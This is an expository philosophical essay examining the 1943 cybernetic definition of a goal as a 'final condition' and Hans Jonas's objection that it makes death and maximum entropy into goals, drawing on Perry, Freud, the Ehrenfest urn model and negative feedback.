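# Defining a goal by the final condition of behaviour, and why death and maximum entropy then count as goals

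## What does it mean to define a goal by the final condition of behaviour?

Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends. A person walks to the kitchen to get a glass of water, and a cat runs to catch a mouse. In each case, the end helps explain why the movement took the form it did. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) recounts that the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that deals with the purposes of things. By then, the rise of mechanistic science in the seventeenth century had already helped set off a dispute over whether a scientific picture of nature has room for the purposes that living things and minds seem to have. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) returns to this dispute in its twentieth-century form.

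If catching the mouse explains the running, then a later event seems to have caused an earlier one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to remove this difficulty while keeping the concept of purpose. They argued that teleology was discredited chiefly because it was taken to imply a cause that comes after its effect, and that scientists had thrown out a useful concept along with a bad one. They proposed defining a goal as a final condition, meaning the state in which a stretch of behaviour ends, described by the object's relations to other objects or events. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later called their paper "the first great paper on cybernetics", the study of control and communication in animals and machines (quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*).

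### The method and the classification

The 1943 method is behaviouristic. An observer picks out an object from its surroundings and studies its output (any change it produces in the surroundings), its input (any outside event that modifies it) and the relation between the two, ignoring the object's inner structure. Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised that organisms are mostly colloids and proteins while machines are mostly metal, but they left such internal differences to another kind of study, which they called functional. Because the behaviouristic method ignores these differences, it can put a cat and a torpedo in the same class.

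This approach defines behaviour as "any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings". In a footnote to his critique, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor remarked that under this definition a perfectly static object behaves as long as the things around it move. A boulder in a stream would qualify. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that the term was too broad to be useful alone, and narrowed it with a series of divisions.

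The first division is between active and passive behaviour. Behaviour is active when the object is the source of the energy in its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive. So is a soaring bird, because it only controls energy that remains in the air outside it. Stored energy counts as the object's own. A torpedo running on a battery that someone charged yesterday is therefore active, because the charging does not drive the propeller directly.

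Active behaviour is either purposeful or purposeless (random), depending on whether an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. Purposeful behaviour is further divided by whether it uses feedback, a word that engineers used in two senses. In an amplifier with positive feedback, part of the output returns as input with the same sign and adds to the signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant negative feedback, in which the difference between the object's present state and a reference state controls the output to reduce that difference.

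Suppose a torpedo that steers by feedback points 4 degrees to the left of its target. If each correction removes half of the error, the error falls to 2 degrees, then 1, then half a degree. If each correction is instead two and a half times the error, the torpedo swings to 6 degrees on the right, then 9 on the left, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same growing swing in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when they lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues tentatively suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

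"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify, because it is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the eye through the brain to the muscles in time to alter it. The distinction is slightly inconsistent. According to the same passage, all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because the object needs some signals from the goal at some time, and the snake does see the frog before it moves.

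The last division splits feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow takes a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues suspected that the nervous systems of rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be one of the things that set humans apart. They also admitted that each of their divisions arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and lumps together everything that lacks it.

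### The definition of "purposeful"

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that a behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a "final condition", one where the object has come to stand, spatially or temporally, in a "definite correlation" with "another object or event".

The words "may be interpreted" bring in an observer but don't limit who interprets or on what evidence. They also fit badly with the definition of purposeless behaviour as behaviour that *is not* interpreted as directed to a goal, because a movement that someone could interpret that way, but nobody has, falls into both classes. Rosenblueth and colleagues expected the objection that the phrase was too vague to be useful, and answered it with the example of voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the muscles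 follow without a separate command for each contraction, so they considered purpose "a physiological fact" rather than an arbitrary interpretation. An experimenter who stimulates the motor region of the brain activates the output pathways without activating a purpose, and they thought this was why physiology had so far largely failed to explain voluntary movement. This is a strange argument for a behaviouristic definition, because it relies on a person's awareness of choosing and on a mechanism inside the skull, while their method was to look only at input and output.

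"Final condition" is harder to interpret. Read plainly, it is the state in which the behaviour ends, as a torpedo's run ends against a ship's hull. But a torpedo that loses its target, runs out of power and sinks ends up on the seabed, and nobody would call the seabed its goal. Perhaps "directed to" means that the goal is the ending the behaviour was heading for, whether or not it got there. Then the observer needs a way to tell that ending from the actual one, and the definition does not supply it. The observer also has to choose when to stop watching. A cat's chase ends with the mouse, its day ends in sleep and its life ends in death. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected in 1953 that, on this definition, death is the goal of life. The phrase had been disputed even earlier. In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener listed their statement that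 a system may reach a final condition among the things he had attacked.

Taylor also commented on the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth and colleagues use once and never define. In a strict sense it means a constant relation between kinds of things, like the relation between the two hands of a clock. Taylor took them to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation, and thought the stricter sense would not change their argument. In the looser sense, though, any two objects are correlated at every moment, because they are always some distance apart. Only the word "definite" could then rule out any of these relations, and a distance of 412 metres is definite enough, just as contact with a hull is.

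The last phrase, "another object or event", places the goal outside the thing that behaves. An observer can therefore see whether the torpedo has met the ship without knowing anything about desires or plans. But the definition fits some familiar cases poorly. For example, an animal that keeps its blood at a steady temperature has reached no new relation to anything outside it, unless the observer counts one part of the animal as the object and the rest as its surroundings.

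Rosenblueth and colleagues had machines in mind as much as animals, and used four machines to argue against the common view that all machines are purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel to behave without purpose. A clock serves its maker's purpose and runs in good order, but there is no specific final condition towards which its movement "strives". A gun may serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so attaining a goal is not intrinsic to its performance. Of the four, only a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism counts as purposeful. It is an example of what engineers had begun to call servomechanisms, machines whose purposeful behaviour is intrinsic to them. These verdicts are sensible, but they rely on the ideas of striving and of being intrinsic, neither of which is in the definition.

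After these examples, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful. The definition gives an observer no procedure for sorting one stretch of behaviour from another. The attempt at precision comes later, with the narrower class of teleological behaviour, which is controlled by the difference between the present state and the final state. Whether that restriction is enough is a separate question. It would be unfair to judge the paper as a finished theory, since Taylor quotes Wiener's later recollection that he and Rosenblueth had expected it to serve only as a programme, with most of the experiments still to be done.

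The 1943 definition still had considerable advantages. It covered the cat and the torpedo with one vocabulary, and it let biologists speak of purpose without claiming that living matter obeys special laws. It also did not require anything in the future to act on the present. When a torpedo homes on the sound of a ship's propellers, the sound arriving now moves the rudder now. The later hit causes none of this, and an observer uses it only to classify the path. Teleology in this sense is the opposite of non-teleology and is compatible with determinism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, still ask how future states such as goals can cause current events, but the 1943 definition does not need an answer to that question.

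### Equilibrium, basins of attraction and entropy

Physicists describe how processes end in terms that don't involve goals. An equilibrium, for example, is a state that a system does not leave unless something outside disturbs it. A ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl is in equilibrium.

The target set is the state, or group of states, that a system tends towards, and the basin of attraction is the larger set of starting states from which it gets there. For the ball, the target set is a single state, rest at the bottom, and the basin includes every release point inside the rim. A ball released outside the rim ends up on the floor. A target set can also be a range, such as room temperatures between 19 and 21 degrees. Not every equilibrium is a target in this sense. A pencil balanced exactly on its point would stay there if nothing touched it, but almost no other starting state leads to that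 position.

Entropy takes a little arithmetic. Imagine 100 gas molecules in a box, and describe the gas coarsely, by saying only how many molecules are in the left half. Many detailed arrangements, or microstates, can fit the same coarse description. Exactly one arrangement puts all 100 molecules on the left. About 10^29 arrangements put 50 on each side. The entropy of a coarse description is the logarithm of the number of microstates that fit it, usually written

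S = k log W,

where W is that number and k is a constant that fixes the units. With k set to 1 and natural logarithms, the entropy of the crowded gas is 0 and that of the evenly divided gas is about 67. The molecules need no tendency of their own towards evenness. They move about, and because nearly all the arrangements open to them are close to even, a gas that starts on the left will almost certainly spread. An isolated system at maximum entropy is in equilibrium: it has no more probable condition to move to.

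### Six test cases

Each of the following processes has an outcome that an observer can name in advance.

- A ball released on the side of a bowl rolls to and fro, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom.
- A wound clock runs down until its spring can no longer drive the hands, and stops.
- A gas let into one corner of a sealed box spreads until its density is the same throughout.
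- An organism feeds, grows, repairs itself and in the end dies.
- A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by comparing two signals, one for the actual temperature and one for the desired temperature, which, as *The Things We Do* points out, a human operator has supplied.
- A target-seeking torpedo corrects its course by signals from a ship until it hits the hull.

In ordinary speech, the torpedo and the thermostat both have goals, at least in a thin sense. The word "final" suits the thermostat poorly, though, because its behaviour has no natural last moment. An organism has goals too, but few people would count its death as one. People don't ordinarily say that the ball, the clock or the gas has a goal. A definition that counts all these outcomes as goals is trivial because nearly every process satisfies it.

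## Why do death and maximum entropy meet the definition?

Hans Jonas thought the 1943 definition was trivial in this way. Rosenblueth and colleagues had called a goal a *final* condition, and in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953) Jonas objected by asking what "final" could mean there.

### Jonas's argument

1. By the definition, a goal is the final condition to which behaviour is directed.
2. "Final" cannot mean "where the object reaches its goal". An observer is supposed to recognise the goal by its finality, so on this reading a goal would be the condition in which the object reaches its goal.
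3. "Final" must therefore mean "where the action ends".
4. An organism's action ends in death, so death is the goal of life.
5. Natural processes run towards maximum entropy, so maximum entropy is the goal of every natural process.
6. If every process has a goal, then all behaviour is purposeful and the definition separates nothing.

Jonas was arguing by reductio ad absurdum, which means refuting a claim by showing that it has an unacceptable consequence. He did not believe that organisms live in order to die. Anyone who wants to keep the definition has to reject a step in his argument or accept that consequence.

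A defender might first say that Jonas misread the paper. Rosenblueth and colleagues clearly did not think that whatever happens last is the goal. They write that "the purpose will not be fulfilled" when a patient with cerebellar disease spills water on the way to his mouth, even though the movement ends with the spill. Elsewhere they describe the error that guides a torpedo as the difference between its present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". The last four words would be unnecessary if every final state were a purpose. So they seem to have had in mind an observer who picks one possible ending and treats it as the goal.

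This is of limited help because the definition has no rule for picking. An observer who picks the drink because the patient was trying to drink already knew the goal and didn't use the word "final" to find it. Jonas probably misunderstood what Rosenblueth and colleagues meant, but his objection holds against the definition as they wrote it.

He also turned two of their own examples against them. They had said that a clock's movement strives towards no final condition. Jonas replied that a clock left to itself runs down. If someone winds an eight-day clock and goes away for a fortnight, then on the eighth day or soon after, the spring becomes too slack to drive the hands and the clock stops. That condition is as definite as a torpedo's contact with a hull. Rosenblueth and colleagues could answer that they meant a clock in use. Its owner winds it every week, and its hands pass the same positions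 every twelve hours, none of which is the last. But then the absence of a final condition depends on the owner, who is not part of the clock, whereas the 1943 method begins by separating the object from its surroundings.

The other example was the roulette wheel, which they described as a machine designed for purposelessness. On Jonas's reading, it has a final condition too, because every spin ends with the ball at rest in a numbered pocket, though which pocket is random. The casino can rely on the ball stopping in one of the 37 pockets of a European wheel, while a gambler who bets on 17 has one chance in 37 of winning. Whether the wheel's behaviour has a predictable end therefore depends on how precisely the observer describes that end, which the definition also leaves open.

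### Perry on tendencies

It seems wrong to call the stopped clock a goal, and the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had published an explanation 26 years before the definition appeared. His *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) examined the view that a process has a purpose when it has a tendency, meaning that it is heading somewhere.

He thought that people speak of a tendency when something remarkable distinguishes the later phases of a process from the earlier ones. A moving body slows down and comes to rest, which is the absence of motion and not just a very small amount of it. Cooling water becomes ice. The energy of the universe spreads out as heat until it can do no more work, which is called heat death. Growth leads to maturity and then to death. Each of these phases brings in something new, and people have good reasons to notice them. Heat death, for example, would make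 life impossible. But none of these phases plays a special part in determining the process that leads to it.

If friction slows a book sliding across a table by 1 metre per second every second, a book that starts at 3 metres per second stops after three seconds. The same friction acts throughout. An observer may find the moment of rest more interesting than the moment when the book was moving at 1 metre per second, but has no better reason to say that the book slowed down in order to stop than to say that it slowed down in order to reach 1 metre per second.

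Perry also considered, and rejected, a more subtle argument that the later phases of a process influence the earlier ones. A law of nature fixes the whole course of a process, and a physicist can use it to work out the past from the future as easily as the future from the past. According to the argument, the present might therefore depend as much on what comes after it as on what came before. Perry thought that this confused the order of inference with the order of events. The speed of a falling body is given by v = gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since its release. After two seconds, a stone in free fall is moving at about 19.6 metres per second, whether the ground is one metre below it or a thousand. A physicist can calculate the earlier speeds from the later ones, but only because the later speeds depend on how long the stone has already been falling.

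For Perry, an event happens "for the sake of" its sequel if it happens because it has that sequel and not some other one. The second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, would describe a purpose only if each change of energy happened at least partly because it was a step towards general dissipation. Physicists do not claim this. Perry applied the same standard to living things, arguing that if growth is only a progression towards maturity and death, it gives no more reason to speak of purpose than a liquid's tendency to freeze.

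Many deaths are not the last phase of a single process. A branch falls in a gale and kills a deer that happens to be under it. Perry discussed such coincidences using examples from the philosopher G. H. Palmer, such as the storm that arose soon after the Spanish Armada sailed. However well someone knew the causes of the storm and the causes of the sailing, they could not infer the wreck from either set alone. Further study might sometimes show that a supposed accident followed from a law, but in Perry's view that would make it determined, not intended. Outside help does not turn an outcome into a goal either. The slope of the land "favours" a river's flow to the sea only in that it is one of the causes of the flow.

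Perry and Jonas agree that coming last does not make a state a goal, and both use the example of a clock running down. Perry distinguished the clock's tendency to equilibrium from a tendency to maintain one. He goes further than Jonas by requiring that the prospect of the outcome make a difference to what happens. Rosenblueth and colleagues could not simply add this requirement to their definition, because it concerns why the behaviour occurs, and they had declared that purposefulness, as they defined it, was "quite independent of causality, initial or final".

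### A gas of 100 molecules

The entropy part of Jonas's argument is easier to judge with a model small enough to calculate. The physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest proposed one in 1907. According to *On an urn problem of Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest* (Takács, 1979), they wanted to resolve an apparent conflict in Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases, where gases spread out irreversibly but are also predicted to return eventually to earlier states.

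Put 100 numbered molecules in the left half of a box. At each step, draw a number from 1 to 100 at random and move that molecule to the other side. If there are n molecules on the left, the chance that one leaves is n/100, and the chance that one arrives is (100 − n)/100. The expected change in a single step is the second chance minus the first:

(100 − n)/100 − n/100 = −(n − 50)/50.

On average, then, each step removes one fiftieth of the excess over 50. The excess is 50 at the start, so the expected number on the left after t steps is

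50 + 50(0.98)^t.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are in base 2. The even split's entropy, about 67 in natural logarithms, is then about 96 bits.

| Steps | Expected number on the left (rounded) | Entropy of that split, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | 7 |
| 11 | 90 | 44 |
| 50 | 68 | 87 |
| 100 | 57 | 95 |
| 200 | 51 | 96 |

The rule that produces this table is equally likely to pick any molecule, whichever side it is on. An even split is not part of the rule, though an observer who saw only the table might well say that the gas was heading for one. When only 40 molecules remain on the left, four moves in ten still go from left to right and make the split less even, and nothing corrects them. When the split is exactly even, the next move always makes it uneven. These numbers illustrate Perry's point that the final phase has no influence on the steps that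 lead to it.

In *Entropy and Time*, Ambegaokar and Clerk ran a version of the model in which 50 fleas jump between two dogs. One dog starts with no fleas, so the first jump must be onto that dog, and the second has a 49 in 50 chance of being onto it too. Its flea count therefore appears to rise steadily at first. After about 50 jumps, sometimes one dog has more fleas and sometimes the other. From about the hundredth jump on, the record has no direction. Large fluctuations build up in the same way as they die away, so someone shown that part of the record backwards could not tell.

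Ambegaokar and Clerk concluded that the direction comes from the starting condition. If a flealess dog had turned up by chance in the middle of a long run, the fleas would almost certainly have been more evenly divided both before and after. The fleas become more evenly divided because an experimenter began with an arrangement that almost never occurs by itself, so it would be odd to count this as evidence that the fleas have a goal.

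The model also poses a problem for Jonas's entropy claim. If "final" means "where the action ends", these molecules have no final condition, because they never stop moving and every possible split eventually recurs. In the long run, all 100 molecules are on the left in one step out of 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a million steps a second, this happens on average once every 4 × 10^16 years or so, roughly three million times the age of the universe. So the claim needs a looser sense of "final", perhaps the range of states in which a system spends nearly all its time. In this model, that range is about 40 to 60 molecules on the left.

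For a real gas, the difficulty exists only in principle. Ambegaokar and Clerk estimated the chance that a litre of gas, about 10^22 molecules, would move by itself into just 99.99 per cent of its container. That chance is one divided by a number whose logarithm is 10^18. Nobody will ever see this happen, so an observer can reasonably say that the gas has finished spreading.

### When does the behaviour end?

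A more practical problem for an observer is deciding when to stop watching. Suppose a navy fires a practice torpedo without explosives at noon. At 12:02 it is halfway to the ship. It hits the hull at 12:04, loses power and sinks, and by 12:10 it is lying on the seabed. A century later it is mostly rust. Two observers of the same torpedo will record different final conditions if one stops at 12:04, when it touches the hull, and the other at 12:10, when it is on the seabed.

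The observer could adopt the rule of stopping when the torpedo reaches its target. This gives the answer most people want, but it returns to the circular reading, because the observer has to know the target before applying the rule.

One rule that avoids the circularity is to stop when the object's own supply of energy runs out. An observer can apply it without knowing what the object is doing. Under this rule, the final condition of a torpedo that misses is being at the place where its battery went flat. For the clock it is a slack spring, and for an organism it is death, or something very near it. The most natural rule that doesn't presuppose a goal therefore leads to Jonas's conclusion.

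The remaining option is to let observers stop watching whenever they like. Then being 1,800 metres from the ship is also a final condition for anyone who stops at 12:02, and every state the torpedo passes through can be its goal.

This dependence on the stopping time counts against the statement that death is *the* goal of life, because an observer could just as well have stopped at the last meal or the first flight. Death doesn't even end an organism's behaviour in the broad 1943 sense, which covers any change in relation to the surroundings, since a carcass still cools, shrinks and gets carried off by crows. But the same dependence supports the conclusion that mattered most to Jonas, that the definition doesn't separate purposeful behaviour from any other kind. For that conclusion, it is enough that an observer may choose death, or a slack spring, as the final condition without breaking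 any of the definition's rules. Jonas did not need the definition to treat the torpedo differently, since he denied that even a successful torpedo has a purpose of its own.

### Death is not maximum entropy

Jonas's two conclusions, one about death and one about maximum entropy, are independent, so either could be true without the other. People tend to repeat them together, as if dying were how the organism reaches maximum entropy.

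The second law, as Ambegaokar and Clerk state it, concerns isolated systems, which exchange neither energy nor matter with their surroundings. An organism eats, breathes and gives off heat, so the law does not require its own entropy to rise. Wiener, one of the three people behind the 1943 definition, wrote in *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter on cybernetics and society, that entropy may fall in a system that is not in equilibrium, or in part of one. The earth is in this position, because its surface is at 50 or 60 degrees Fahrenheit and receives light from a sun at many thousands of degrees. Wiener added that sooner or later we shall die and that, as a separate event, the whole universe will very probably undergo heat death.

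A fresh corpse is far from equilibrium. It is at about 37 degrees Celsius in a room that may be at 20, and it takes many hours to cool. A kilogram of its fat would still release about 37 megajoules if burned. Its proteins, membranes and bones are still largely in place, and bacteria will live on them for weeks. A fresh corpse is therefore much more like the living animal than like a body that has reached equilibrium with the air and soil.

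An animal's body can even lose entropy as it dies. When an animal freezes to death in the snow, its body cools and its water turns to ice, which brings the body's entropy below what it was in life. The surroundings gain more entropy than the body loses, so the second law holds for the two together.

The two claims also need different stopping times. An organism stops acting after a day or a century. Its remains reach equilibrium with their surroundings much later, and heat death, if it comes, is far later still. If the goal is whatever comes last, the goal of life is heat death, and death is only a stage on the way. If the observer stops at death, maximum entropy is not the final condition, because the body hasn't reached it yet. So Jonas can't hold that each is the single goal of the same stretch of behaviour.

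He doesn't need that claim. A reductio needs one unacceptable consequence, and he has two, each obtained by choosing a stopping time that the definition permits. He should drop the word "every" from the entropy step, because although a gas in a sealed box reaches maximum entropy, or close to it, a stopped clock's brass and steel could go on corroding for centuries. The clock still meets the definition as he reads it, since that reading requires only an ending.

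### Could death really be the goal of life?

A reductio fails if someone accepts its consequence. Most people would side with Aristotle, who held that an end is what is best, not merely what is last. But Sigmund Freud wrote in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920) that "the goal of all life is death". He meant this seriously, although he called his reasoning speculative and at one point said he would be relieved if it proved mistaken.

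Freud reached this conclusion from his observations, not by analysing the word "goal". He had held that mental life pursues pleasure and avoids pain, and that dreams fulfil wishes. But people who had survived a disaster kept dreaming that they were back in it, and patients in analysis relived painful childhood episodes that had never given them any pleasure. He inferred a compulsion to repeat that was older than the pursuit of pleasure and independent of it.

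He then extended the idea to all living things. He proposed that an instinct is a tendency in living matter to restore an earlier condition. He cited fish that travel great distances to spawn in waters where, as many biologists believed, their ancestors had lived. He also cited embryos, which he took to repeat the forms of all their ancestors as they develop. Biologists have since abandoned this idea in the strong form that he relied on. If every instinct restores an earlier condition, the goal of life must be a condition that life has left. Lifeless matter existed before living matter, and he assumed that everything alive dies from causes within itself. By this reasoning, the goal of life is to return to lifelessness.

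Animals go to great lengths to stay alive, which is an objection to calling death their goal. Freud answered that an organism resists only deaths that come from outside, because it is protecting its own path to death. In his account, long and complicated lives are detours on the way to death. Changes in the environment forced these detours on living matter, and the instincts then preserved them.

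Freud was less sure of the assumption about internal causes, and tested it against the biology of his time. An American biologist named Woodruff had bred a single-celled pond animal through 3,029 generations, moving the offspring to fresh water after each division, and had found no sign of ageing. When he left the animals in their own waste products, they weakened and died. Freud decided that such results did not settle the question, but they do create a small problem for Jonas's fourth step. When a single-celled animal divides, its individual career ends, but there is no corpse. An organism's action therefore ends in death for these animals only if division counts as dying. At least one biologist whom Freud discussed was prepared to say that it does.

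Freud's claim that death is the goal of life is probably false, but it makes sense, so Jonas cannot simply dismiss it as absurd. His objection has to rest on the grounds for asserting it. Freud proposed a cause inside the organism, a tendency that shapes behaviour because the behaviour leads back to lifelessness. Perry demanded this kind of claim, and evidence about instincts could count against it. On Jonas's reading of the 1943 definition, death is a hedgehog's goal simply because hedgehogs die, so evidence about instincts is irrelevant.

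The two versions also differ on particular cases. If a car kills the hedgehog, the hedgehog has attained its goal under the definition as Jonas read it, but for Freud it has missed its goal, because it died from an outside cause and not in its own way. Freud also needed a second group of instincts, the sexual ones, which work to prolong life, because a drive towards death could not explain everything animals do. He remarked that he had arrived at the philosophy of Arthur Schopenhauer, for whom death was the result of life and to that extent its aim. Jonas expected his readers to reject this inference from result to aim, but Freud's argument does not depend on it.

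Without such a theory, a goal that every organism shares is of very little use. Suppose a fox chases a rabbit. The rabbit may reach its burrow and die two winters later, or the fox may catch it. If death is the goal, the rabbit attains it either way, so an observer cannot say that one run succeeded and the other failed. Nor can the observer use the goal to explain why the rabbit turned towards the burrow, because the fox, which ran a different way, and the grass, which stayed still, have the same goal. The patient who spills the water and the healthy person who drinks it would also be equally on course for that goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defended purpose as a concept "necessary for the understanding of certain modes of behavior", but a goal common to all behaviour doesn't help anyone understand a particular mode of it.

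## Do the definition's own restrictions exclude death and equilibrium?

Jonas based his reductio on the word "final", but the 1943 definition has other restrictions that might exclude death and maximum entropy. Purposeful behaviour must be active, its goal must involve "another object or event", and an observer must be able to interpret the behaviour as directed to that goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could also fall back on their narrower class of behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

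### Active behaviour

Gravity moves a ball to the bottom of a bowl, so the ball is not the source of the energy and its behaviour is passive. Rest at the bottom therefore cannot be its goal. A wound clock's behaviour is active because its own spring drives the hands, and an organism's is active because it burns food it has already eaten. So the restriction to active behaviour still allows stopping to count as the clock's goal and death as the organism's.

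Even the ball's classification as passive depends on whether its stored energy counts as its own. Lifting the ball up the side of the bowl stores energy, much as winding a spring does. Physicists assign this energy to the ball and the earth together, so an observer studying the ball alone can say that the energy lies outside it, like the energy of the rising air under a soaring bird. But by the same reasoning, the behaviour of a grandfather clock, which runs on a falling weight, is passive, while that of a spring clock that shows the same time and stops in the same way is active.

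The thermostat has the opposite problem, because it should count as active but doesn't. The device on the wall switches a boiler on and off, and the heat comes from the boiler's fuel. Like the soaring bird, the device only controls energy outside itself, so Rosenblueth and colleagues would have to call it passive. The thermostat can have a goal only if an observer counts the boiler and its fuel as parts of the object.

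Under the definition, a soaring buzzard looking for voles is passive and a burning log is active. These results are odd because the source of an object's energy has little to do with whether it has a goal.

### Another object or event

A gas in a sealed box passes the first test, since nothing outside pushes its molecules apart. But its even density is a relation among its own parts. An isolated gas enters no new relation to anything else when it reaches maximum entropy, so on a literal reading this is not its goal. The universe is an even clearer case, because there is no other object for it to be correlated with, so heat death could not be its goal however final it was. Jonas therefore goes too far when he moves from gases and the like to *every* natural process.

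The same literal reading seems to exclude death and the slack spring, since each is a condition of the object itself. But this doesn't fully answer Jonas, because an observer can redescribe the endings as relations to other objects. A dead deer lies on a particular patch of ground, a stopped clock's hands no longer turn relative to the wall behind them, and a gas at equilibrium presses evenly on the walls of its box. The definition doesn't say which correlations are "definite" enough, so an observer can still count any of these as a goal. Another problem with the literal reading is that it excludes an animal's steady blood temperature along with its death.

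A mug of tea fits the definition without any redescription. It starts at 80 degrees in a room at 20 and cools until it reaches the temperature of the air, which is a more definite relation to another object than most. The tea also counts as active, because the heat it gives off has been stored in it since it was poured. The same is true of a corpse, which cools to the temperature of the air from 37 degrees.

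### "May be interpreted"

The definition requires only that an observer *may* interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal, so the tea still counts even if one observer declines to interpret it as heading for room temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues may have relied on observers' good sense to keep out silly cases, but Freud did interpret life as directed to death.

Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives three objections to the more general proposal that a system has a goal only relative to someone's interest in it. First, the proposal implies that there would be no goal-directed systems without humans. Second, nobody takes an interest in most of the goals that organisms pursue, and some forms of life may never be discovered. Third, caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

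The word "may" lets the definition cover undiscovered life. A worm in an ocean trench has a goal if an observer *could* interpret it as having one, even if nobody ever sees the worm. But some possible observer could also interpret the tea as having a goal, so a definition that requires only a possible interpretation excludes nothing. Requiring an actual interpretation would make the worm's goals depend on who has visited the trench. Under either reading, an observer who denies that the tea has a goal needs a reason, and the phrase doesn't provide one.

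### Negative feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues never settled whether purpose requires negative feedback, as the example of the snake's strike showed. If it doesn't, Jonas's objection still holds for every process that lacks such feedback. But requiring feedback would mean that the snake has no goal when it strikes at the frog.

The snake meets their weaker requirement, that signals from the goal arrive at some time. Another of their examples is a machine that an engineer has set to hit a luminous object, although the machine cannot detect light. Only the engineer saw the light, so the machine meets the requirement only if the engineer counts as part of it.

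A defender might make feedback compulsory and accept losing the snake as an example. Jonas granted that this would give the definition real content, which he explained by contrasting a planet with a steered torpedo. The sun's gravity, to which the planet responds, also moves it, just as a strong magnet on a ship would move a steel torpedo. A steered torpedo responds to the sound of the ship's propellers, but that sound is far too weak to push it anywhere and only affects which way the rudder turns. If the sound delivers a millionth of a watt to the torpedo and the engine delivers 20 kilowatts, the engine is 20 billion times as powerful as the signal.

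The steered torpedo's response to sound depends on how its parts are arranged. A technician could swap two of its wires so that the same sound made it turn away from the ship, whereas no rearrangement of a planet's parts would make the sun's gravity repel it.

Without Jonas's contrast, the tea would probably pass the feedback test as well. By Newton's law of cooling, its temperature T changes at the rate

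dT/dt = −k(T − 20),

where k is a constant that depends on the mug. If the gap between the tea and the room halves every 15 minutes, it goes from 60 degrees to 30, then 15, then 7.5. The error of a torpedo that halves it with each correction shrinks by the same rule. In both cases, the difference between the present state and the final state determines how fast the object changes, which is how the 1943 paper describes teleological behaviour.

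But in the tea, the temperature difference itself drives the heat out, and the mug has no separate supply of energy for a weak signal to direct. A weak signal that releases a separate supply of energy is not sufficient either, since a shout can release an avalanche, which corrects no error. The defender needs negative feedback to mean that an error signal directs a separate source of energy and the result reduces the error.

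This version also excludes death. Bedau describes how a mammal keeps its blood at about 90 per cent water. When the proportion rises, the kidneys remove more water, and when it falls, the muscles release more. A mammal that loses control of such quantities is likely to die, but nothing in this system measures how far the animal is from death and acts to reduce that distance.

| Outcome | Is the energy the object's own? | Is it a relation to another object? | Does an error signal steer the object there? |
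|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at rest in the bowl | No | Yes, the bowl | No |
| Clock stopped | Yes | If the observer picks one | No |
| Gas evenly spread | Yes | If the observer picks one | No |
| Organism dead | Yes | If the observer picks one | No |
| Tea at room temperature | Yes | Yes, the air | No |
| Thermostat's room at 20 degrees | Only with the boiler included | Yes, the room | Yes |
| Torpedo touching the ship | Yes | Yes, the ship | Yes |

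### Is "error" circular?

To fill in the table's last column, an observer must know what counts as an error. Rosenblueth and colleagues described negative feedback as control by the margin of error "with reference to a relatively specific goal". The observer therefore needs to know the goal first, so the defender cannot use the error to identify it. Pickering's more recent description in *The Birth of Cybernetics* has the same difficulty, since it refers to systems that reduce the gap between a current state and "an intended state" without specifying who intends it.

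In a footnote to his 1950 critique, Taylor restated the idea without mentioning a goal. He said an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing. This avoids the circularity but is too broad. The faster a motorboat goes, the harder the water resists it, until at perhaps 12 knots the resistance balances the engine. The boat supplies its own energy, and its speed is a relation to the water. Unless the word "indirectly" rules this case out, 12 knots would be the boat's goal, even though a boat at full throttle is just going as fast as it can.

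An engineer can break the circle by pointing to a part of the machine. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, gives the example of a toilet tank. A float rests on the water and closes the inlet valve when the water has risen far enough. Moving the float along the link that connects it to the valve changes the level at which the valve closes, so the float's position on the link is a physical set-point. A plumber can find it without asking what the owner wants or waiting for the tank to fill. The set-point stays the same even if a crack keeps the tank from ever filling. According to Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, most writers on teleological terms had tried to replace them with non-teleological ones, and the set-point is a good candidate for a replacement.

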